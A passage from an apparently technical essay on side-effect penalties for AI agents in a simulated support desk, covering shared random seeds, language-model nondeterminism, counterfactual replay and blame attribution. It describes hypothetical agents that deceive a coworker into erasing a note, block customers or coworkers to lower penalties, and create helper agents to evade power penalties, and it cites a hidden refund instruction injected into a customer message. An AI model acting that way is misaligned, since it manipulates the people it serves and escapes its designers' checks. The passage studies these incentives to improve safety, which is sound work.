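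In Armstrong's example, a robot earns $r$ points for reaching a blue button eight steps away. The penalty uses attainable utility with one auxiliary goal, a red button worth $p$ points, which the robot has no other reason to visit. The direct route starts seven squares from the red button, passes within three squares of it, and ends seven squares away again. The robot's prospects on the auxiliary goal rise and then fall, so the total for this route is

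$$r\gamma^8 - 2p(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7)$$

Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for the next $n$ turns, where $n$ is more than 30. It needs to go south to reach the red button but not the blue one. Its prospects on the auxiliary goal fall once, when it imposes the ban, and then it can take the direct route without further penalty:

$$r\gamma^8 - p(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{n+3})$$

With $r = 2$, $p = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $n = 40$, the robot ends with 0.36 points without the ban and 0.39 with it. It gives up a move it would not have made anyway, only because having the move available would raise its penalty. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a ban of this length would leave the robot with fewer points than no ban, though a shorter one might still leave it with more.

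The argument applies to the stepwise, whole-episode and starting-state references. With the last two, the reference robot stays seven squares from the red button, so the actual robot loses points whenever it could reach the button sooner. It can avoid this by making sure it always needs at least seven turns to get there.

In a follow-up, Armstrong traced the problem to deviation measures that depend on the best the agent could do, rather than to restarting the reference at every step. A plain count of records doesn't depend on what the agent could do, so by this argument an agent gains nothing from giving up an action it wouldn't have used.

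Shah replied that a reward like the attainable-utility penalty, which depends only on the latest state and action, normally produces consistent agents. The inconsistency appears because the ban lies outside the modelled environment but still affects the penalty. If the designer adds the ban to the modelled state, the agent is formally consistent, but its penalty still depends on whether it has restricted itself, which the designer wanted to prevent.

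Another commenter suggested that the answer depends on what calculates the penalty. If a program outside the agent calculates it and always assumes that the agent has its full set of actions, the ban doesn't lower the penalty. An office simulator could do this by calculating the penalty with the agent's original permissions. But the penalty would then also ignore real changes in those permissions, such as a support agent giving itself administrator rights.

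A reply to *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* points out that self-restriction isn't always bad. An agent might gain only the specialized power its task requires and give up the more general power that would otherwise come with it. For example, before getting access to payment records for one refund, a support agent could give up its ability to export them.

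## Random behaviour in the simulator and the use of shared seeds

Until now, Dana has corrected the address on order B at step 4 in every run unless something stopped her. A more realistic Dana would correct it on some days and not on others. A do-nothing run would then be only one of the ways the day could have gone, and the agent's run could differ from it by chance alone.

### How independent draws reward interference

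The proof that the do-nothing reference removes interference covers only deterministic worlds. Krakovna and colleagues give an example of a random world in an appendix to their 2020 paper. The agent's default is to stay in one spot in a room. A human walks in and, 10% of the time, knocks over a vase. The agent should leave the human alone when this happens, and it should avoid breaking the vase in the other 90% of cases.

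Suppose the agent loses 1 point if the vase ends up in a different state from the vase in the do-nothing run, and the two runs use independent random draws. If the agent leaves the human alone, the vase breaks with probability 0.1 in each run. The states differ when it breaks in exactly one of them:

$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$$

If the agent guards the vase, the vase always survives in the actual run, and the states differ only when it breaks in the do-nothing run. That happens with probability 0.10, so the agent does better by guarding the vase.

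With a *shared seed*, both runs use the same random draws, so the human knocks over the vase in both runs or in neither, unless the agent intervenes.

| What the agent does | Expected penalty, independent draws | Expected penalty, shared seed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the human alone | 0.18 | 0 |
| Guards the vase | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Breaks the vase | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The same calculation works for any event with probability $p$. With independent draws, the average penalty is $2p(1-p)$ if the agent leaves the event alone, $p$ if it prevents the event, and $1-p$ if it forces the event to happen. The agent minimises this penalty by making the likelier outcome certain, preventing the event when $p$ is below one half and forcing it when $p$ is above one half. When $p$ is below one half, prevention lowers the average penalty by $p(1-2p)$ compared with leaving the event alone. This reduction is largest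 at $p = 0.25$, where it is 0.125 points.

Counting only losses doesn't help, because the agent then gets an average penalty of 0.09 for leaving the human alone and no penalty for guarding the vase. Comparing the agent's run with many do-nothing runs and averaging the penalties doesn't help either, because the averages are still 0.18 and 0.10.

These small amounts add up in an office. Suppose the support desk has 20 other records, and coworkers edit each one with probability 0.5. An agent that does nothing will differ from an independent do-nothing run on 10 records on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. CARELESS erases a note and so loses 1 point more than CLEAN on average, but the designer would need about 40 runs of each for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

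If coworkers edit each record with probability 0.5, the agent has no reason to interfere. But if the probability is 0.25, the agent loses an average of 7.5 points when it leaves the coworkers alone. If it can make all 20 records read-only by changing one setting, it loses an average of only 6 points, one for the setting and five for the missing edits. With a shared seed, it would lose nothing for leaving the coworkers alone and would still lose an average of 6 points for blocking them.

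### Simulated people who write text

Chance plays a much larger part when language models control the coworkers and customers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It usually picks each token at random, with probabilities that depend on the whole conversation so far. If one token differs between two runs, the probabilities for all the later tokens can differ too.

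In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how quickly repeated runs of the same task diverge under the same conditions. They collected 60,000 runs of coding agents built on three open models. Pairs of runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. For one model, the median first difference came at token 5.

In one pair, the agents had to change the part of the Django web framework that splits lists into pages. Their reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, until one wrote "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first agent then looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

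The behaviour of simulated customers also varies. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025) reports that when a model played a user with fixed instructions, the longest and shortest conversations usually differed by one to three turns. If a customer asks one more question, a coworker may open another record, and the two versions of the office then diverge.

Free text also makes the plain count of records less useful. The agent loses 1 point if Dana writes a note on order B in both runs but words it differently. It loses the same amount if it stops her from writing the note, so the penalty does nothing to protect the note.

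### Fixing the seed in both runs

Krakovna and colleagues suggest judging the agent against a specific version of events, in which the human either was or wasn't going to break the vase. They would therefore apply their test for interference to each random seed separately. They add that it's unclear how to implement this outside simulated environments.

In a simulator, the designer can copy the seed as part of the fork. The seed is the starting number for a random number generator, a program whose output looks random but follows entirely from that number.

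If every chance event uses the same random draw in both runs, an idle agent's penalty is zero for every seed, so the earlier argument against interference still holds.

The designer now needs a separate do-nothing run for each seed. Training attempts that use the same seed can still share one run. But with only a few seeds, the agent might memorize how each simulated day turns out, so the designer would want to keep adding new seeds.

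### Keeping the random draws aligned

Giving both runs the same seed isn't enough to keep their random events matched if all the simulated actors draw numbers from one generator. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, use simulated epidemics to explain the problem. Suppose one run includes a placebo vaccine, but the program still draws a number for each vaccinated person to check whether it worked. Every later event then gets a different number than it would have without the vaccine. People may catch the disease or escape it only because of this shift.

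In the support desk example, suppose the generator's next two numbers are 0.62 and 0.15, and Dana corrects the address if her number is below 0.25. In the do-nothing run, she gets 0.62 and leaves the address alone. In the actual run, the agent looks up order A, and the simulator uses 0.62 to decide whether the lookup fails, so Dana gets 0.15 and corrects the address. The agent loses a point for her correction, even though its lookup affected her only by using up a random number.

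From then on, the two runs are effectively independent, and the agent again gains by preventing unlikely events. The penalty may also discourage the agent from looking things up, since any action that uses a random number can cause mismatches between the runs.

A common remedy is to give each type of event its own random number generator, so that Dana's decisions no longer depend on how often a lookup draws a number. But Buffalo and colleagues point out that one event can still change the numbers that other events of the same type receive. If Dana and a colleague share a generator and the agent's work gives the colleague one more decision to make, Dana receives different numbers.

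Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) divide the random numbers more finely in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*.

1. Each kind of decision has its own generator, with a seed that depends on the decision's name and the overall seed.
2. At each time step, the program moves the generator to a position that depends only on the time, however many numbers it used before.
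3. The generator produces a whole row of numbers, and each simulated person takes the one at a fixed place in the row.

People who enter the simulation later need fixed places too. The program can't number them in order of arrival, because one run may have more arrivals than the other, so it draws each newborn's place using a parent's random numbers. New support tickets have the same problem. If the refund creates an additional ticket, numbering tickets in order would give every later ticket a different random number. The simulator should therefore identify each ticket by its customer and purpose.

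Buffalo and colleagues do without a running sequence. They calculate each random number directly from the seed and a label for the event:

$$U_e = g(s, \text{event}_e)$$

Here $s$ is the seed, $\text{event}_e$ is the label, and $g$ is a function that scrambles the two into a number that looks random. For Dana, the label could be "corrects address, Dana, order B, Monday", so her number is the same whatever else happens that day.

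Someone still has to decide which events count as the same in both runs. In an example from Buffalo and colleagues, a patient has an appointment with an infectious health worker in one run, while an equally infectious colleague takes over in the other. If the random number is tied to the appointment, the patient is either infected in both runs or in neither. If it is tied to the pair of people, the second run needs a new number. Either choice is coherent, and Buffalo and colleagues stress that a program can't make it automatically. An office simulator needs a similar decision when Dana answers a customer's call in one run and a colleague answers it in the other.

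Some events occur in only one run. If a vaccine saves someone's life, that person may later have children who don't exist in the other run. Aligning the random numbers doesn't remove such differences, and it shouldn't, because the vaccine caused them.

### How much alignment gains

In epidemiology, researchers share random numbers to measure small effects with fewer runs. If $X$ and $Y$ are the outcomes of two runs, then

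$$\operatorname{Var}(X - Y) = \operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Y) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(X, Y)$$

The covariance, $\operatorname{Cov}(X, Y)$, is large when chance raises or lowers both runs' results together, which makes the difference between the results less noisy.

Klein and colleagues compared their method with a single generator that had the same seed in both runs. In a simulation of a treatment for bleeding after childbirth, their method needed 38 times fewer runs for the same precision in maternal deaths when 10% of women received the treatment, and 3 times fewer when 90% did.

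The gain also shrinks over longer periods. In a simulation of male circumcision to prevent HIV, the method reduced the number of runs needed to estimate infections averted over 5 years by a factor of 24, but over 50 years by a factor of only 1.4, because the programme had by then affected most of the population. With a single random number generator, continuing the programme appeared to cause infections in many pairs of runs.

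These results favor shared random numbers for side-effect penalties, since a careful agent in a short episode changes little. But the penalty depends on alignment more than the epidemiologists' estimates do. The epidemiologists average differences that can be positive or negative, so chance differences cancel out over enough runs. A side-effect penalty counts every mismatch as positive, so chance differences add up and give the agent the wrong incentive, which more runs would estimate more precisely but not correct.

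### Getting a language model to repeat itself

If Dana is a language model, she may write different replies in the two runs even when her random numbers are aligned and she reads exactly the same messages.

A model's *temperature* setting controls how much chance affects its choice of tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test in which a large open model answered the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

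The main cause was how much other traffic the server had. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order in which it adds up numbers. Computers round the result of each addition, so a different order can change the total slightly. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one the model picks.

Fixing the seed doesn't prevent this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes randomness in choosing tokens, which a seed controls, from numerical variation in the server's calculations, which it doesn't. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's service, in which differences were rare but did occur. Even a rare difference matters in an office simulation, because it can change everything a simulated person does afterwards.

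Temperature 0 delays these differences more than it prevents them. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model that usually diverged at token 5 had a median first difference at token 56 with temperature 0, but the overall scores varied about as much as before.

A designer who runs the model on dedicated servers can solve much of the problem. Thinking Machines Lab made the order of additions no longer depend on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers became identical. In a separate speed test, processing 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. The LMSYS software also accepts a separate seed for each request, so answers are repeatable even above temperature 0. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another system, LLM-42, that guarantees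 repeatable answers only for the requests that need them, which would suit a simulator that shares a server with other users.

For models accessed through a company's API, the simulator can instead save every reply in the do-nothing run. If a simulated person has exactly the same prompt at the same point in the actual run, the simulator reuses the saved reply, which also saves computation. This stops working for a person once anything in their prompt changes, so the designer should leave out details that the person wouldn't see. If Dana's prompt contains a log of everything that happens at the desk, the agent's refund changes her prompt even when she has no reason to notice the refund. If she would notice it, her reply may be a real reaction to the agent.

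### Comparing distributions

A designer who can't align the random draws can compare how often each outcome occurs with and without the agent. In the vase example, the vase breaks in 10% of do-nothing runs. If the agent leaves the human alone, the vase also breaks in 10% of runs, so the penalty is 0. If the agent guards the vase, it never breaks, and the penalty is 0.10. Both penalties are the same as with a shared seed.

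To measure side effects in SafeLife, where the spawners make the outcome random, Wainwright and Eckersley sampled 1,000 states with the agent and 1,000 without it. Each set came from a single run, which they continued for 1,000 steps after the end of the agent's episode. This assumes that watching one board for long enough shows roughly the same range of states as looking at many boards once each. They consider this assumption safe in SafeLife because patterns there either settle down or keep regrowing quickly.

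For each type of cell, they calculated how often it occupied each square in the two sets. They then measured the *earth-mover distance*, the least total effort needed to turn one pattern of frequencies into the other, as if moving piles of earth. Moving a cell $D$ squares costs

$$\tanh(D/5)$$

which is about 0.2 for one square and close to 1 for a long distance. Adding or removing a cell costs 1. An object that has moved slightly therefore counts much less than one that has disappeared, and two random areas with a similar density of cells count as nearly the same.

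Two samples of 1,000 states, both without the agent, still differ by about 10% of the average number of random cells. This explains the score of about 0.1 for untouched yellow cells in the earlier results. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 1% would take 100 times as many states.

With too few runs, the comparison still rewards interference. If the designer uses ten runs on each side of the comparison in the vase example, chance differences in the frequencies give an agent that leaves the human alone an average penalty of 0.100 points, the same as for guarding the vase. With 100 runs on each side, that penalty falls to about 0.034. Rarer events need more runs. For example, if an event has a 1% probability, the designer needs more than a hundred runs on each side before leaving it alone draws a smaller average penalty than preventing it.

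SafeLife's shortcut of continuing one run wouldn't work for a simulated office, because after another 1,000 steps it would be a different day, with new orders and the consequences of old ones. The designer would need separate runs, including new runs of the agent. In the earlier example, one do-nothing run takes 500 model calls, so 1,000 of them would take 500,000.

Wainwright and Eckersley recommend their measure only for testing agents. It takes a lot of computation and is most meaningful at the end of an episode, and an agent trained on it could learn to do well on the test without learning to avoid side effects in general.

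Comparing distributions also misses some interference. Suppose the agent always stops the human from breaking the vase, but breaks it itself in a random 10% of runs. The vase breaks as often as before, so the penalty is 0, but it would be 0.18 with a shared seed. This is one reason to prefer the specific comparison Krakovna and colleagues suggest.

### Replaying a model's choices with the same noise

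Even when Dana's prompt has changed, the simulator can keep her luck the same in both runs. The method relies on a way of choosing tokens called the Gumbel-max trick. For each possible token $v$, the program draws a random number $U_v$ from a fixed bell-like distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability $P_v$, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_v \left(\log P_v + U_v\right)$$

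This selects each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. To replay the choice in another run, the program keeps every $U_v$ and changes only the probabilities.

Suppose Dana's model gives probability 0.6 to "fix" and 0.4 to "wait", and the random numbers are 0.1 and 0.9. Adding each random number to the natural log of its probability gives totals of −0.41 and −0.02, so Dana waits. If the agent's work changes the probabilities to 0.65 and 0.35, the totals become −0.33 and −0.15, and Dana still waits. Over all possible random numbers, this shift changes Dana's choice 5% of the time. With two independent draws, the choices would differ 47% of the time.

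Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, applied the method to a language model that configures a mobile phone network, to predict what would have happened if the operator had worded a request differently. They reused the language model's random numbers and ran a simplified simulator of the phone network. They treated the randomness of the actual phone network as unknown, so they trained another neural network to infer a suitable simulator seed from the original results.

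They then compared the prediction with a true counterfactual, which they obtained by rerunning the more detailed network with its original seed. Over 100 test cases, their average error for data speed was 0.15. The error was 0.28 when they reran the detailed network independently, even though it was more realistic than their simulator, and 0.33 when they reran the simplified simulator with a random seed. In this task, sharing the randomness mattered more than using a more realistic model. The designer of an office simulator has an easier job because the seed is already known.

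Reusing the noise for each token can also give absurd results. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) object in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that the method always makes the token from the original run more likely in the new one, even if its meaning has changed. In their example, a player in a text game meets a bear and chooses option 2, to hide. In another version, the player meets a lion, and option 2 is to confront it. Reusing the noise makes the cautious player more likely to confront the lion.

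Something similar could happen if Dana chooses from a numbered list of tasks and the agent's refund adds a task at the top. In free text, once two replies differ in length, the noise for the twentieth token may apply to a different part of the sentence in each, much as the numbers from a single generator are used for the wrong events.

Pona and colleagues therefore carry over the meaning of an action instead of its tokens. They sort the original action into a category, such as cautious or bold, then infer which category would be likely in the new situation and choose an action that fits it. This requires only samples of the model's output, not its internal probabilities. In a game and two writing tasks, the resulting actions matched the meaning of the original ones better than actions from a token-level method did.

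The categories need to be narrow enough to preserve the differences that matter to the question, but not so narrow that the method becomes hard to interpret. In a simulated office, a designer could have the simulator choose Dana's decision from a short list, using a random number reserved for that decision, and then ask the model to write the message. If the deviation measure also compares decisions instead of wording, a rephrased note no longer counts as a change.

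### Causal Agent Replay

Resampling can show which step of an agent's run led to a bad outcome, but chance complicates the answer. Jaineet Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a customer's message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. Shah's program keeps the run unchanged up to a chosen step, has the model choose again at that step, and then lets the agent continue. It does this many times and measures how often the outcome is still bad.

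Resampling a step also resamples every step after it. Suppose the agent makes the wrong decision 30% of the time, and only that decision affects the outcome. If the program resamples the earlier lookup, the agent also decides again, so bad outcomes fall from 100% to 30%. The lookup appears to have caused 70 percentage points of the harm. Resampling the decision gives the same result. But if the program keeps the decision and resamples the call to the refund tool, the outcome is still bad every time.

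Shah's rule is to choose the latest step at which resampling still makes a clear difference, which here is the decision. Shah calls this step the *point of commitment*, after which deciding again no longer rescues the run. In a statistical test, a difference is "clear" if the confidence interval for the effect excludes zero.

The rule works less well when two mistakes cause harm only together. Changing either one prevents the harm, so each seems fully responsible. For such cases, Shah uses Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over different combinations of steps held fixed. In an artificial example with two equally responsible steps and an irrelevant one, the program gave them 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, for a total close to the correct 0.91.

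A stepwise penalty with a lookahead rollout has the same weakness as the simple resampling test. If the two copies draw their random numbers independently, the agent can lose points for a harmless lookup because Dana happened to decide differently later. After an episode, Shah's rule can help a designer trace a deviation to an action, but it needs many reruns for each step. Shah notes that shared random numbers would better isolate a step's direct effect, but leaves this for later work because sharing them is hard once two conversations have diverged.

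Replay may not be exact, so the program also reports how often a replayed agent takes the same actions as before. Shah found that replay was exact for a locally run model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed. The evidence for the attribution method comes from artificial examples with known causes, so it doesn't yet show how well the method works in a busy office.

### Measuring the noise floor

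Before training an agent, the designer can measure the *noise floor*, which is the size of the penalty when the agent has done nothing wrong. The simplest test uses the penalty's deviation measure to compare two do-nothing runs.

*WatchPoint* (2026) describes such a test for agents that build websites. A simulated user gives feedback only after the agent's first attempt has failed, so adding the user can't affect that attempt. The researchers compared first attempts from runs with and without the user, all at temperature 0. Scores differed on 27 of 50 projects, and 113 of 980 tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. With another model, 12.7% of tasks changed. A designer who didn't know about this noise could easily have mistaken it for an effect of the simulated user.

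For an office simulator, different pairs of runs detect different faults.

| Pair of runs | Source of any mismatches |
|---|---|
| Two idle runs with different seeds | Ordinary chance in the simulated office |
| Two idle runs with the same seed | Unrepeatable model output or state missing from the fork |
| An idle run and a run with harmless actions, same seed | All of the above faults with a shared seed, plus misaligned random numbers |

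Two idle runs use the same random numbers in the same order, so they can match perfectly even with a single generator. A run with harmless actions is therefore also needed, and it serves the same purpose as the placebo vaccine in the example from Buffalo and colleagues. In this run, the agent might look up several orders without changing anything or contacting anyone. If Dana behaves differently than in an idle run, the random numbers are probably misaligned. A perfect match is reassuring but doesn't prove that the numbers will stay aligned after other actions.

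Subtracting the noise floor from the penalty doesn't change what the agent gains by interfering. In the vase example with independent draws, subtracting 0.18 gives an average penalty of 0 for leaving the human alone and −0.08 for guarding the vase, so the agent still does 0.08 points better by guarding it. If the designer subtracts after each run and sets negative results to zero, guarding the vase remains better for the agent, because each mismatch gives a penalty of 0.82 and mismatches happen more often when the agent leaves the human alone. The noise floor is more useful for finding the records that differ most often, so that the designer can align the random numbers that determine them.

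## Coworkers and customers who react to the agent

Sharing random numbers between two runs removes the differences caused by chance, but not those caused by people noticing and responding to what the agent has done.

Suppose the customer gets an automatic notice when the agent refunds order A at step 2. The notice reminds the customer of other business, so at step 5 the customer opens two new tickets, one to buy the same item in a larger size and one to complain about an earlier parcel. In the do-nothing run, none of this happens. Even if the notice counts as part of the refund, CLEAN now loses 2 points under the whole-episode reference.

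The agent loses as much for the new sale as for the complaint. Lindner and colleagues make a similar point about an AI running a chemical plant. If the AI found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, a penalty on change would discourage it from using it.

### Closing the ticket form

The agent could avoid the two tickets by switching off the form customers use to open them, which changes only one setting. The table shows the agent's total penalty for the episode, with β = 1 and a lookahead that includes step 5.

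| Reference | Refund only | Refund, then close the form | Close the form, then refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-episode, counted once at the end | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Stepwise without lookahead | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stepwise with lookahead | 2 | 5 | 1 |

With the whole-episode reference, the agent gains a point by stopping the customer from filing tickets. With stepwise lookahead, it gains the point only if it closes the form before making the refund, because the rollout for the refund then contains no tickets.

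This is interference, but both reference states pass the formal test for it because that test sets the task reward to zero. Without a task reward, the agent has no reason to make the refund, so there is no reaction to suppress. The incentive to suppress reactions appears only when the agent has a task that people will respond to.

The blog post *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* calls an agent clingy if its penalty leads it to prevent other people's effects as well as its own. A commenter doubted that penalising reactions would lead an agent to immobilise people, since that would also be a large effect, and suggested that the agent might instead avoid influencing them unduly. The objection is plausible for crude obstruction. If ten other customers were going to use the form that day, closing it would add 11 points to the agent's penalty. But blocking only this customer's account would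 still add just 1 point and avoid 2.

A smaller β doesn't solve the problem. Lindner and colleagues point out that when ordinary actions have far-reaching consequences, a strong penalty stops the agent from acting at all, while a weak one fails to prevent real damage. Sending messages is an ordinary action in an office, and most messages get some response.

### When a coworker does the task instead

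People also react to an agent that does nothing. Suppose Dana notices the unanswered request at step 6 and makes the refund herself. The do-nothing run then ends with the task done.

This helps if the count includes order A, because the agent's refund then matches the reference at the end, and the agent has no reason to cancel it after collecting its reward. But the reference now also includes Dana's mistakes. If company policy forbids the refund and Dana would have made it anyway, an agent that correctly refuses loses a point because the company kept the money.

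The manager might also restart the idle agent, as Armstrong and Levinstein expected people to do with an AI that failed to start. A participant in the discussion under *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* thought people might try a different design instead. The new AI might also reason about what would happen if it did nothing, and it is unclear where that series of AIs would end. In a simulator, the designer can keep the agent idle even after a restart. The do-nothing run then shows people coping with a broken agent, which may not resemble an ordinary day at the office.

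### Fresh reactions and replayed actions

The simulator can handle the other people in the comparison in two ways. It can let them *react afresh*, so that Dana and the customer respond to a desk where the agent has done nothing. All the do-nothing scores so far assume this. Or it can *replay* them by recording the changes they made in the actual run and repeating those changes at the same times.

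*Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* supports replay in settings where earlier actions never affect which later actions are possible. People may change their minds in response to the agent, and the paper argues that the agent shouldn't be blamed for what they choose. Replay therefore uses a comparison in which the person behaves as if the agent had carried out its plan, while the agent does nothing.

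Adding a behaviour called PERSUADER shows what each method measures. In this behaviour, the agent refunds order A and falsely tells Dana that the note on order C is out of date, so Dana erases the note. The count below includes the customer's two tickets but not the agent's message.

| Behaviour | Others react afresh | Others' completed changes replayed |
|---|---|---|
| CLEAN | 2 | 0 |
| CARELESS | 3 | 1 |
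| PERSUADER | 3 | 0 |
| BLOCKER | 9 | 2 |

Replay removes the unfair deduction from CLEAN, because the two tickets now appear in both runs. It also removes every deduction from PERSUADER, even though the business loses the same note as it does with CARELESS.

BLOCKER's low score under replay has another cause. The clean-up job and Dana changed nothing in the actual run, so there is nothing to replay, and the drafts and the wrong address remain in both runs. The designer can partly fix this by running scheduled jobs afresh in the comparison run and replaying what people *tried* to do. The job then deletes the drafts there and Dana's save succeeds, so BLOCKER loses 7. But if Dana sees the lock and doesn't try to save, there is no save to replay.

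### When replay breaks down

Some actions can't be replayed in the comparison run, where the agent is idle. Suppose the agent opens a case file for the refund, and Dana adds a separate comment record to it at step 6. In the comparison run, there is no file for Dana to comment on. If the simulator skips the comment, the agent loses 2 points, one of them for a comment Dana chose to write. If the simulator creates the missing file so that Dana can comment, the agent loses nothing, even for opening the file itself. If the simulator lets Dana react afresh from that point on, the comparison is no longer a replay.

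*Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* has a similar example with a vase. The agent pushes the vase to the left, which puts it within reach of a person who then decides to break it. In the replay where the agent does nothing, the person can't break the vase, so the penalty still counts the broken vase against the agent.

The post therefore proposes a stepwise comparison with lookahead, on the condition that the agent loses points only for differences that also occur in the actual outcome. An agent that knocks a vase off a table and catches it loses no points, because the vase never broke. The same condition would help the jumping agent that Lindner and colleagues describe, which can't prepare for its landing in a lookahead rollout.

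Matching events between runs is harder when the number of events changes. In *Unveiling Bias in Sequential Decision Making*, David, Cochran and Zayas-Cabán (2023) studied 27,831 emergency department visits and found that sending one patient to the area for less urgent cases significantly affected the care of later patients. In such services, earlier decisions can also affect how many later cases there are, so David and colleagues measure effects only on later cases that actually occur. A support desk has the same difficulty, since a ticket may exist in one run but not the other.

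Replay also needs a full fork, not just a transcript. Liu and Li (2026) note in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that text alone can't undo irreversible operations or restore an outside service that has since changed. Even a fork helps only if everything the agent interacts with is inside the simulator.

### Getting other people to do it

*Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* presents a trade-off that may be fundamental. Penalizing the agent for everything people do in response to it gives it a reason to restrict them, but if none of their reactions count, it can get them to do things it would be penalized for doing itself.

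The post asks how a penalty could distinguish an agent that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one whose action merely precedes a person's decision to break it. It suggests that any answer may require value judgments about which kinds of influence are acceptable. In the support desk example, PERSUADER's message was false, but a true message could have led Dana to erase the same note, and a program that compares records can't determine which message was acceptable.

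An agent could also work through another program. Naiff and Goel report an argument that deviation measures based on the agent's own abilities may miss this. If the agent loses points for becoming more powerful, it can create a separate helper and let the helper become powerful instead. On a support desk, giving administrator rights to another automated assistant might have this effect. The agent can't use this method to avoid a penalty that counts only its lost abilities, since creating a helper doesn't restore them.

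### Splitting an effect between people and the environment

Fresh reactions include effects that pass through other people, and replay tries to leave them out. Another option is to measure those effects separately.

In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) simulate a hospital where an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician can override it. They compare three versions of events to find how much of an alternative recommendation's effect would come through the clinician's response.

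1. The AI makes the alternative recommendation, and everyone responds to it.
2. The AI makes its original recommendation, and events unfold as recorded.
3. The AI makes its original recommendation and keeps to its recorded later actions, but the clinician acts as in version 1.

The difference in outcome between versions 3 and 2 is the effect through the clinician. In cases where treatment had failed, Triantafyllou and colleagues looked for alternative actions that would have given at least an 80% chance of success. With fairly high trust in the AI, the effect through the clinician exceeded 75 percentage points for nearly 40% of the AI's alternatives. The better outcome could therefore depend heavily on how the clinician responded, even if the recommended treatment was no better for the patient.

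A later paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), accounts for the whole effect. It examines a failed treatment in which the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had given drugs to raise blood pressure instead, the treatment would have had about an 82% chance of success.

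| How the change affects the outcome | Gain in probability of success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Later decisions by the AI and the clinician | 0.374 | 45.6% |
| Changes in the patient's condition | 0.446 | 54.4% |
| Total | 0.820 | 100% |

To write the split as a formula, let $a$ be the actual action and $a'$ the alternative. $Y(x,y)$ is the outcome if the environment responds to action $x$ while everyone later behaves as they would after action $y$. Then

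$$Y(a',a') - Y(a,a) = \big[Y(a,a') - Y(a,a)\big] + \big[Y(a',a') - Y(a,a')\big]$$

The first bracket changes only people's later behaviour, and the second then changes the environment's response. The parts always add up because $Y(a,a')$ cancels.

The parts may not add up if the designer measures each one separately from the actual run. Suppose the agent changes the return deadline in a shared letter template from 30 days to 3, and the software announces the new template. Dana sees the announcement and sends the letter to three customers. The deadline is now wrong in four places, the template and the three letters. If Dana had sent nothing, only the template would be wrong, so three errors pass through her and one through the environment.

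Starting from the do-nothing run instead gives a different answer. If Dana sends three letters from the original template, none of them is wrong, so no errors are attributed to her and all four are attributed to the environment. Changing only the template gives one error, and changing only Dana's behaviour gives none. The other three errors, those in the letters, occur only when both change, so the order of the calculation determines where they are counted. For a penalty on something the agent has done, the actual run is the natural starting point.

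A designer could use the split to give less weight to effects that happen through people. At half weight, the agent would lose 2.5 points for the four wrong deadlines. But PERSUADER would lose only half a point for getting Dana to erase the note, while CARELESS would lose a full point for erasing it directly. The discount would give an agent a reason to manipulate people instead of doing the same damage itself.

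Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using the split to assign blame according to what someone could foresee. In the hospital case, they divide the effect that passes through later decisions between the clinician and the AI. A clinician who couldn't have predicted the AI's responses would bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10.

The method of dividing an effect among agents can miss the influence of people who only give instructions. In one experiment, a language model directed two robots that carried objects. When one robot picked up a different object, the language model changed its instructions, but it received no share of the effect because it couldn't alter the environment directly. The robot that carried out the new instructions received all of the effect through later decisions. The method could miss the influence of a manager in a simulated office in the same way.

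Outside a simulator, these calculations also need an assumption about chance, because several causal models can fit the same records but give different answers about what would have happened.

### Changes that later events hide

The do-nothing references depend on whether a change would have happened without the agent. Lawyers call this the but-for test. The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) defines a causal effect the same way. In its example, Zeus dies five days after a heart transplant. The transplant caused his death if he would have been alive without it.

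The test can mislead when other actors make similar changes. In a case of *pre-emption*, the agent deletes the four expired drafts at step 1, before the clean-up job would have deleted them at step 3. In a case of *overwriting*, the agent puts a garbled address on order B at step 2, and Dana's correction replaces it at step 4. In both cases, the desk ends up as it would have without the agent.

| Reference | Drafts deleted early | Address garbled, then corrected |
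|---|---|---|
| Whole-episode, counted once at the end | 0 | 0 |
| Whole-episode, deducted at every step | 8 | 2 |
| Stepwise without lookahead | 4 | 1 |
| Stepwise, compared once after step 4 | 0 | 0 |

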